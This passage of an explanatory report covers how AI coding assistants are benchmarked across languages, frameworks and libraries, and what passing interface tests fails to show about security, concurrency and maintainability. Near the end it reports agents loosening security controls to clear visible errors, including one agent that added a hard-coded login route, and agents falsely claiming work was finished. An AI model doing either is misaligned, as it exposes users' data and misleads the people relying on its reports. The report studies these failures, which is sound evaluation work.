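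Comparing libraries in a single language avoids some of these problems. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had six models write short Python programs with 170 libraries and compared 188 pairs of libraries that do similar jobs. The library with more GitHub stars scored higher in 57.4% of pairs (95% interval 50% to 64%), only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that popularity doesn't largely determine how well models use a library.

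Clear differences between rival libraries were also fairly rare, appearing in 11% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues stress that in 86% of pairs the better library changed with the model, but much of this variation could be noise. If the two libraries in each pair were equally good and each model's winner were random, all six models would agree on only one pair in 32, so the winner would change in 97% of pairs.

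The scores are weak evidence that the programs work, because the evaluators didn't run tests on them. They used another model to score correctness, efficiency and reliability, and formulas to score how easy the code was to read and maintain. Claude Sonnet 4 came last overall partly because its many input checks lowered its maintainability score.

The study's most striking figure, a quality gap of 84%, comes from comparing one GPT-4o answer that used the mapping library Shapely with one that used another, GDAL. The task was to read a map file and convert its coordinates. The study describes GDAL as a library for reading and converting such data, and Shapely as one for working with geometric shapes. GDAL was therefore the better tool, and a model could know both libraries equally well and still produce this gap.

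### Versions that changed after training

Even when a framework has plenty of public code, much of it may be out of date. For example, the web framework Ruby on Rails has had a command since version 7.1 that adds a PostgreSQL rule that can prevent overlapping bookings. A model that learned mostly from older Rails code might write its own check instead. In App-Bench, several assistants failed outright because they used outdated functions.

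*Agents on Rails* measures how often models use the features that Rails provides. The Rails Foundation (2026), which promotes the framework, commissioned it from the software firm Evil Martians to find out which models write good Rails code. In the first report, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 21 small jobs in an existing application called Writebook, such as fixing a bug or closing a security hole. The best solution to each job uses one specific Rails function, which the job description doesn't name, but hidden tests accept any solution that works.

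Claude Opus 5 led in August, solving 58 of 63 runs. Its recall, the share of runs in which it came up with the intended function without seeing it first, was only about a third. One report lists Opus 5 as having the highest recall, at 35%, but two others list that figure for Claude Fable 5, and the September update lists Opus 5 at 32%. In that update, Claude Fable 5.1 also solved 58 runs, with 41% recall.

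Recall can be low for reasons other than outdated knowledge. Fable 5.1 was the first model to mention `quote_column_name` unprompted, though the function is nearly as old as the Rails database library. The counts also leave out functions that a model came across while working. Opus 5 found the intended function in the output of its commands in a further 14 runs. To isolate the effect of version changes, an evaluator would have to give a model the same jobs in two versions of Rails, one released before the model was trained and one after.

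Recall was also loosely connected with success. When the model recalled the function, 92% of runs succeeded, compared with 87% when it wrote its own version. Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) note that Claude Sonnet 5 had higher recall than Claude Opus 4.8 (25.4% against 15.9%) but solved six fewer runs. Recall may matter more to a team that has to maintain the code, since a home-made version of a Rails function is extra code to look after.

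The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look things up as they could in ordinary use. Because every task is in Rails, the results can't show whether models do better in Rails than in Django or Express.js. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* credits the framework's conventions, short code and decades of public examples with making agents more effective. That may be true, but testing it requires a second framework. The benchmark has since added multi-step work in new and existing applications, which is closer to building a booking system, but it still covers only Rails.

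### Error messages and type checking

If the assistant writes `start` where the server expects `start_time`, a type checker reports the mismatch before the program runs, and the assistant can fix it without help.

Jayakar considers this one of the main reasons for the results of Fullstack-Bench, in which the assistant Cursor added a back end to three finished interfaces. The back ends were Convex, Supabase, and the Python framework FastAPI with the data store Redis. A person reported errors and gave hints when Cursor got stuck.

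| Application | Convex | FastAPI and Redis | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12/12 in 4 min | 12/12 in 27 min | 11/12 in 30 min |
| To-do list | 22/22 in 12 min | 20/22 in 30 min | 22/22 in 23 min |
| File storage | 33/34 in 60 min | 11/34 in 60 min | 16/34 in 60 min |

Convex did best of the three, although it is newer than FastAPI, the most established. In one case the model supplied a field that Convex fills in itself. The type checker reported the error, and the model corrected it. With FastAPI, the model mixed up two kinds of Redis data, and nobody noticed until a person tested the application. Type checking also helped when the assistant stopped too early, because the remaining errors showed which files still needed work.

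However, Jayakar co-founded Convex, and his company designed the test, the templates and the instructions. The test has one result for each combination, from early 2025. The person also had to give four hints for the Convex version of the file application, more than for either rival. One was to use TypeScript's `any`, which switches off type checking for a value. The summary of the podcast episode *Benchmarking AI Agents on Full-Stack Coding* (Casado and Jayakar, 2025) presents type safety as a way to reduce variation between runs, but measuring variation requires several runs of the same task.

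Convex also differs from the other two in ways unrelated to types. It updates the page automatically when data change, so the assistant didn't have to write that part, and its access rules are ordinary TypeScript functions. Many of the assistant's problems with Supabase came from row-level security, which Tran and colleagues also found to be a common source of failures in Vibe Code Bench. PostgreSQL has had row-level security for years, so a long public record doesn't guarantee that models can use a feature. To measure what type checking contributes, the evaluator could have the assistant build the same applications in the same stack with the checker on and off.

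Other evidence suggests that strict languages can make small jobs more expensive. For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Code write a very simplified version of Git, a tool for tracking changes to files, in 13 languages. The experiment took 600 runs in total, according to InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026). Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, while statically typed languages, which check types before a program runs, took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. But this was only one small program, with few files for type checking to keep consistent. In the contest problems, Java, also statically typed, was no more expensive than Python for Gemma and about a third more expensive for GLM-5.2.

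### Templates, examples and documentation

If a model is unfamiliar with a framework, one remedy is to give it the documentation. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a description helps only if it contains something the code doesn't show. For the booking system, a note that cancelled meetings no longer block a room could help a model adding a feature, but a note that the function `overlaps` compares two bookings would not. By this reasoning, documentation for SeaORM should help a model unfamiliar with it, because the application's own code doesn't explain the library. However, the experiments used small codebases and didn't test unfamiliar web frameworks.

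Kryukov and Petrov report in *Agents on Rails* that adding Rails guides and API documentation made GPT-5.6 Luna use the intended functions more often but barely changed its success rate. Letting it reason for longer raised the rate from 73% to about 86%. Rails is a well-known framework, so the documentation may have contained little that was new to the model.

Agents may also not read the documentation they have. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that, in real development sessions, API references made up only 1.3% of agents' use of documentation, while instruction files written for agents made up 35.4%. It is unclear whether reading the documentation improved the code, but the makers of a niche framework might help agents more with a short instruction file than with a longer reference manual. Mistral AI's *Rails testing on autopilot* reports that one such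 file raised its agent's quality score from 0.68 to 0.74 when the agent wrote tests for Rails applications.

Giving models worked examples is the best-supported way to narrow gaps. Zhang's team gave the models a good program that used the same library for a different task. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the average gap between rival libraries fell from 5.96 points to 3.28. Half of the pairs were chosen because their gaps had been large, and gaps chosen that way tend to shrink when measured again. But picking the best of three fresh answers reduced the gap only to 5.45, so the examples probably caused most of the drop. For pairs that had been nearly equal, an example sometimes reversed the order or widened the gap.

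### Tests and harnesses made for popular tools

Some of the difference between stacks may come from the evaluation. *AutoCodeBench* made little-used languages look easy, and the missing starter code in the LeetCode test may have made them look harder than they are.

The start-up check can also favour one stack. On the 92 tasks in ABC-Bench that required setting up the environment, GPT-5 got fewer than half of the servers to start. Of those that started, more than 80% passed the tests. An evaluator who recorded only the final result might conclude that GPT-5 wrote bad server code, when its main problem was installing and starting the server.

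The harness also affects the overall score. GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its ABC-Bench attempts in OpenHands and in fewer than a fifth in mini-SWE-agent. The harness might affect some stacks more than others. For example, one that handled long compiler messages badly could lower scores in Rust more than in JavaScript. The published results don't break the harness comparison down by language, so they can't confirm this.

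### How to isolate the effect of the stack

A fair comparison of the booking system in Express.js with Prisma and in Actix Web with SeaORM should give both versions the same specification, down to the API addresses, the database columns, and the rule for back-to-back meetings. The simplest approach is to give both the same finished interface, as Convex did, and have the assistant write only the server. If the interface is part of the test, the specification should name a framework for it in both stacks, which the Django prompt in the 2025 study did not do.

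The tests should work only through the browser, the API and the database, so they don't depend on the server's language. Both stacks can use PostgreSQL, so the same query can count the rows in `bookings`. The graders shouldn't know which stack they are testing, and the evaluator should alternate between stacks instead of finishing one first, in case the provider updates the model halfway through.

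Rust takes longer to compile than JavaScript takes to start, so if both get an hour in total, the assistant has less time to work in Rust. The evaluator can exclude compile time or set a limit long enough that hardly any build reaches it. If the start-up check gives the server three minutes to respond, as in Vibe Code Bench, compilation should finish before the clock starts. For each stack, someone who knows it well should write the start-up procedure, and the results should list start-up failures separately.

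A competent programmer should then build the application in each stack, and both reference builds must pass every test. If the Rust reference fails a test that the Express.js one passes, the test probably depends on something specific to Express.js. A second check, used in ABC-Bench, is to remove a feature from the working version and confirm that the tests then fail. It also helps to record how long the programmers take. If experienced people need twice as long in Rust, some of the assistant's extra effort is due to the stack itself and not to gaps in the model's knowledge.

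This design measures the gap between two stacks but doesn't explain it. To test a possible cause, the evaluator has to change it in both stacks and compare the effects. Suppose providing documentation raises the success rate from 50% to 65% in the niche stack and from 85% to 90% in the mainstream one. The gap falls from 35 points to 25, so missing documentation may account for about 10 of the 35 points. The same method works for type checking, templates and framework versions.

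Comparing one pair of stacks also can't show that popularity causes the difference in results, because the two differ in too many other ways. Testing that requires a range of stacks, including popular ones with poor error messages and niche ones with good error messages. Convex's result is interesting mainly because it goes against the usual pattern.

### Fifteen successes against nine

Suppose an evaluator builds 17 applications once in each of two stacks, with these results:

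| | Works in the second stack | Fails in the second stack |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the first stack | 8 | 7 |
| Fails in the first stack | 1 | 1 |

Of the 17 applications, 15 succeeded in the first stack (88%) and 9 in the second (53%). Nine had the same result in both stacks, so only the other eight help to decide which stack is better. Seven of those eight succeeded in the first stack but failed in the second, and one did the reverse.

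If neither stack were better, each of those eight would be like the toss of a fair coin. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. One has no wins for the second stack and eight have exactly one. The result could have been just as lopsided in the other direction, so the count is doubled:

p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.07

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. If the two stacks were equally good, a split of 7 to 1 or more extreme would occur about 7% of the time. The first stack is probably better, but the evidence falls short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The 7% figure is not the probability that the stacks are equal, and a result above 0.05 doesn't show that they are.

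A single build can also move the result well to either side of the threshold. If the one application that worked only in the second stack had failed there too, the split would be 7 to 0 and p would be 0.016. If one of the seven had worked in both stacks, the split would be 6 to 1 and p would be 0.125. Rebuilding the same application often changes the outcome, as the repeated builds in Vibe Code Bench showed.

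Several builds per application reduce this problem. If the booking system works in five of five builds in the first stack and three of five in the second, the difference for that application is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The evaluator averages these differences over the 17 applications, and the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √17. Treating the 85 builds in each stack as independent would make the result look more certain than it is, because the five builds of each application share the same difficulties.

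Testing more applications helps even more. With 34 applications and the same proportions, the split would be 14 to 2 and p would be 0.004. But six stacks make 15 pairs, and one of the 15 p-values could easily fall below 0.05 by chance, so an evaluator should choose the important pairs in advance.

### Whether the gaps steer developers

Like Gu and colleagues, Zhang's team worries that AI assistants could push developers towards tools that models already handle well. Researchers have measured only the first step of this suspected feedback loop, how well models use each tool, and the results are mixed. The six-stack study found large gaps but measured them imprecisely. Most gaps between rival Python libraries were small, and popularity barely predicted which library did better.

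Zhang's team bases the second step, the switch to those tools, on the assumption that developers naturally prefer tools with which models write better code. That is plausible, but development teams also choose a framework based on whom they can hire, the systems they already have, and the speed they need. Developers may not notice a small gap in code quality, and they have less reason to switch if a better model or a worked example removes it.

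TypeScript's rise on GitHub in 2025 fits the argument but doesn't show that coding assistants caused it. A better test would compare pairs of similar tools over several years to see whether those that models handle better gained users faster after assistants became common. An experiment could also randomly assign developers different assistants and record which stacks they choose.

Assistants could also steer people toward a framework for reasons that have little to do with code quality. When an office manager asks for a booking system without naming a framework, the assistant or its system prompt chooses one. If the choice is always React, each such request produces another React application, even if the model would have done just as well in Svelte.

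Toolmakers can counteract this. Jayakar writes that Convex will adjust its design to suit coding agents, and the Rails Foundation now pays for a benchmark of its own framework. If smaller projects can also adapt to agents, with good examples and clear error messages, they may narrow the gap before they lose many users. Nobody seems to have measured this effect either.

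## What a working application does not show about software quality

The comparisons between models and between stacks all depend on a tester using an application and seeing it work. When a browser agent books Room 4 for Ana and the meeting appears in the calendar, the test shows that this build accepted this booking, entered in this way, in a nearly empty database. It doesn't show whether the build would accept a booking that runs past midnight, whether the office could safely put the system online, or how hard it would be to change next year.

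### Twenty passes and no failures

Suppose the booking system passes all 20 of its workflows. If each use failed with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p that still gives such a run a 5% chance comes from

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, the perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, or one use in seven. The "rule of three", a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tests, gives 15%. Applications in Vibe Code Bench have about ten workflows each, so one that passes them all could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 consecutive passes.

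The workflows aren't a random sample of what users do, although this calculation treats them as one. The evaluators write them from the specification, and many repeat the same steps, such as signing up, so 20 workflows provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would. But some workflows test cases that users rarely meet, such as a post one letter over the limit, so the application might fail less often in everyday use than the tests suggest.

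The limit also applies only to uses like those tested, so twenty workflows tested with one user at a time provide no evidence about how the application behaves with two users at once.

### Two people, one room

Here is a plausible conflict check on the server:

```
const clashes = await findOverlapping(room, start, end);
if (clashes.length > 0) return refuse("Room already booked");
await saveBooking(room, start, end, user);
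```

A booking application that works when each request finishes before the next begins may still double-book a room if two people press "Book" for the same time at almost the same moment.

| Time | Ana's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks for clashes, finds none | |
| 5 ms | | Looks for clashes, finds none |
| 10 ms | Saves her booking | |
| 15 ms | | Saves his booking |

Ana and Ben both see "Room booked". The double-booking workflow described earlier can't reveal this fault because Ben makes his request only after Ana's booking is in the calendar, so the build could still pass every workflow.

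One repair is to have the database enforce the rule. In PostgreSQL, with a standard extension switched on, it takes one command:

```
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD CONSTRAINT no_double_booking
  EXCLUDE USING gist (
    room_id WITH =,
    tsrange(start_time, end_time) WITH &&
  );
```

PostgreSQL then rejects any new row with the same room and an overlapping time, even if the requests arrive simultaneously. The time range includes its start but not its end, so back-to-back meetings are still allowed.

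The fault matters more in applications where many people book at once. If Ana and Ben each click at a random moment within the same minute, and the server takes 10 milliseconds between checking and saving, the chance of a double booking is about 2 × 0.01/60, or one in 3,000. An office might go years without a double booking, but a site selling concert tickets, with thousands of people clicking in the first second, would have one immediately. The fault is easy to miss, and two thirds of the Calendly copies in SWE-Marathon-Ext had it.

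### Back ends that work and still let attackers in

Interface tests mostly follow the intended use of an application, but attackers use it in other ways. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests both intended use and attacks. It has 28 scenarios, each with a description and an OpenAPI file. Models build every scenario in 14 back-end frameworks from six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

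*BaxBench* first runs functional tests on every finished server, then attacks it with working exploits that security experts wrote for that scenario. According to the *BaxBench* website, some exploits send malicious requests from outside, and others look through the application's stored data for passwords or secrets that it should have protected. The main score counts a server only if it passes all the functional tests and every exploit fails.

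On average, exploits succeeded against about half of the servers that passed the functional tests, so those tests alone did not show whether a server was secure. The best model produced a server that was both correct and secure in only 38% of tasks.

Vero and colleagues preferred exploits to static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. A successful exploit proves that a hole exists, but a server may still be insecure if the exploit fails, so the true share of insecure servers could be higher than half.

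Models did worse in less widely used frameworks, including Lumen for PHP and Actix, the server framework of the Rust stack in the 2025 study. This is better evidence about niche tools than most of the six-stack comparison, because the scenarios, tests and exploits were the same in every framework and nobody had to judge by eye whether a server worked. But the tests covered only the back end, and 28 scenarios per framework are too few to rank frameworks with similar results.

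### What newer models do on the same tests

Those results date from 2025. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs from October 2026 on the same 28 scenarios.

 The table shows how many of the working servers resisted every exploit in each run.

| Run | No security reminder | Security requirements supplied | Reminder written to match the exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
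| Direct call, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

Without a security reminder, between 65% and 75% of the working servers were secure, compared with half in 2025. The averages aren't directly comparable, though, because these runs cover only two popular Python frameworks.

Supplying security requirements raised the share of working servers that were secure in every run, to between 83% and 86%. But fewer servers worked, so the number that were both working and secure barely changed, rising from 17 to 18 in one run and falling by one or two in the others.

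Even the first run's count of 17 secure servers may be too high. Five of the 28 servers got no security verdict and only two failed to work, so at least three of the 17 counted as secure although no exploit had given a result.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a general instruction to follow good security practice. With all three models, the instruction substantially raised the share of servers that passed both the functional and the security tests. A non-programmer such as an office manager could easily add such a sentence to any request, though few would think of it.

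Higher functional scores don't necessarily mean better security. In the April 2026 results of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, where agents work on existing code, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex. Its security scores were 24.0% and 22.4%. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in low security scores, but that wouldn't explain why a 22-point difference in function came with a difference of less than two points in security.

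Exploits take experts a long time to write, and public ones can end up in training data. To avoid both problems, *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses GPT-5 to write the scenarios, tests and exploits. It compares the results with the experts' versions for the original scenarios, then generates 40 new scenarios. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) also uses a model to write the tests for its 450 tasks. It rebuilds each project in a fresh container, then runs separate functional and security suites.

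### A database open to strangers

Database access rules that are too loose have no visible effect on a working application. A user can book a room and see a correct calendar even if anyone on the internet can read the table that stores the bookings. Rules that are too strict are easier to notice because they block valid bookings, as in Vibe Code Bench.

The databases behind some sites built with Lovable had insufficient row-level security, so people who hadn't logged in could access users' data. A tester who checked only that users could see their own records would have missed the problem. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Deng, Fan and Meng, cites the official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, which rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

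An application can pass interface tests because the assistant weakened its security. When a database rule blocks an action that the user should be allowed to take, the assistant can either correct the rule or loosen it. Both changes make the workflow pass, and loosening is easier. Deng, Fan and Meng traced 100 vulnerabilities in real applications to repairs of this kind, where an AI agent removed a visible error by weakening a security control. In one case, the agent got round a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password.

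Those 100 come from an audit of 200 applications publicly available online. The team searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and kept only projects where AI had written at least 90% of the code. AI agents searched the code for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers then checked each remaining candidate vulnerability, confirming 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and 64% had broken access control, which let users reach data or actions they should not have been able to.

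A normal test misses some of these faults. One application had a login page that never checked the password; a note in the code marked that step as work for later. Such a build passes a test that signs in with the right password, so the tester also has to try a wrong one.

Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed. By the rule of three, that puts the miss rate below about 15%. It is less certain that the sample represents AI-built software in general. Half of the projects in the larger collection had their first and last changes within about eight days of each other, so many may have had little review. Without an audit of human-written applications by the same method, the 91% figure also can't show that AI made things worse.

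### Code that works and is hard to change

Using an application doesn't show whether its code is easy to maintain. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), Kashif, Li and colleagues examined maintainability in ten projects that they built with Cursor, including a web shop, a blog and a till system. One researcher guided Cursor through each project feature by feature, tested the results and reported errors, but wrote no code. The projects average 16,965 lines.

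Two researchers then checked every requirement by hand. On average, 91% were complete. Of the 16 incomplete requirements, 11 were missing and 5 were implemented with faulty logic.

The team ran two static analysers on the code. CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues, most often duplicated code and functions with too many branches. SonarQube reported 4,805 issues, and the team rejected about a third of them (1,612) as false alarms. Many of the remaining 3,193 are minor, such as a condition phrased in the negative, but SonarQube rated 318 of them as critical or worse.

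Duplication, for example, matters because a programmer may later fix one copy of the code and miss the others. In a vocabulary app, six functions that create easy, medium and hard quizzes share about 150 duplicated lines and have only about 30 lines of their own. The booking system could have the same problem if Cursor wrote the overlap rule once for new bookings and again for changed ones. If a programmer then corrected the rule for back-to-back meetings in only one place, Ana could book a new meeting at 11:00 but not move an existing one to 11:00.

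A high functional score did not mean fewer of these issues. The two projects that met the most requirements, a social network and the blog, had 46 and 39 SonarQube issues per thousand lines, the highest rates of the ten. A chart maker with almost as high a functional score had fewer than six. Different tools and languages probably explain part of that range, since SonarQube has different rules for each. Without human-written versions of the same projects, the counts can't show whether Cursor's code is worse than a programmer's.

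SonarQube also flagged 194 accessibility problems, such as form labels that aren't linked to their fields. People who use screen readers depend on those links. A browser agent that works partly from screenshots can fill in the form without them and pass it, but the Playwright script shown earlier would fail because `getByLabel('Room')` uses the same link to find the field.

*SWE-WebDevBench* (Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi, 2026) covers a much wider range of qualities. It rates six app-building platforms on 68 metrics, from understanding the client's business to running the finished product. Each platform had one evaluation in each of three subject areas. No platform scored above 60% for engineering quality or above 65% for security, where the target was 90%. Scores for handling simultaneous requests went as low as 6%.

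With only 18 evaluations and 68 metrics, some very low scores are likely to occur by chance, and Saxena and colleagues call for larger studies. They also have a commercial interest, as the forum post *Building an open benchmark* describes the benchmark as one for "AI coding platforms like ourselves". Still, their description of polished interfaces that hide missing or broken back ends fits what Lu and colleagues found with database logs.

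### Adding the next feature

A test of an application's first version can't show how well the assistant will add features later, such as recurring meetings. Vibe Code Bench covers only the first version, which is why Vals AI calls it "zero to one" internally. Its companion, Vibe Code Bench 1-100, covers later requests.

In ViBench, Zhong and colleagues test models on building new applications and on adding features to existing ones. None of the nine models got above 46% pass@1 on either kind of task, and seven did worse when they had to extend their own code. This suggests that a model can write code that passes its tests but makes later features harder to add. Results from the later ViBench 2.0 suggest that newer models handle this better.

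*FlowCheck* (2026) describes a smaller study that followed the same projects through several changes. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each built four applications, including a scheduler for workshop speakers, then added a feature, reorganized the code and modified a feature. The researchers wrote down their expectations before each application was built and checked them by hand after every stage. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one for every application and every system.

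Security can also get worse as an application grows. In one project audited by Deng, Fan and Meng, the agent added an access check for a new group of API addresses but left 11 older ones unprotected. They attribute 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to changes that reached only part of the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* also reports that agents wrote less secure back ends when the surrounding code was insecure, and more secure ones when it was secure. A security flaw in the first version of the booking system may therefore reappear in the code for recurring meetings.

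Snorkel AI publishes results for SlopCodeBench, which measures both function and code quality as models extend 36 programs through 196 checkpoints. The top three entries passed the core tests at 69% to 74% of checkpoints but met the strict standard at only 14% to 16%. Entries with similar scores can also differ in code quality. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on the ranking measure, at 32.1% and 31.6%, but Sol's code scored more than twice as high for verbosity (0.376 against 0.158).

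### Why running the application still comes first

Interface tests are still necessary, because a booking system with tidy code and strict access rules is useless if nobody can book a room. Tran and colleagues defend their method as measuring "what users actually care about rather than code syntax", and that seems right for a first check.

A reviewer who only reads the code can also give credit for things that don't work, such as a correct overlap function that the server never calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a similar problem when coding agents built other AI agents. Recurring failures included "hollow runtimes behind code that looks complete" and unsupported claims that the work was finished. *From Runnable to Shippable* likewise argues that reading the source files isn't enough to establish whether a web application is correct, and that someone has to deploy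 and use it. Static analysers can also report faults that don't exist, as SonarQube's false alarms show.

Evaluators can check much of what interface testing misses by running the application in other ways. They can even partly test maintainability by asking someone to add a feature such as recurring meetings, recording how long it takes, and then repeating all the old tests.

The table lists the main qualities, a check for each, and how much a passed interface test shows about it.

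| Quality | Check that bears on it | What a passed interface test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | A workflow for every requirement | The tested functions work in the tested cases |
| Lasting storage | Restart the server, then look for the saved data | Little, unless the test includes a restart |
| Simultaneous use | Send two requests at once and count the rows | Nothing |
| Access control | Try forbidden actions through the page, the API and the database | Permitted actions work; forbidden ones may work too |
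| Protection of passwords and keys | Inspect the code and the stored data | Nothing |
| Accessibility | Use the application with a keyboard and a screen reader | Little, if the tester works from screenshots |
| Speed with many users | Load test with realistic numbers of users and records | It is fast enough for one user and little data |
| Maintainability | Code review, static analysis, a timed change | Almost nothing |
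| Room for new features | Add a feature and repeat all the old tests | The first version works; the next may not |
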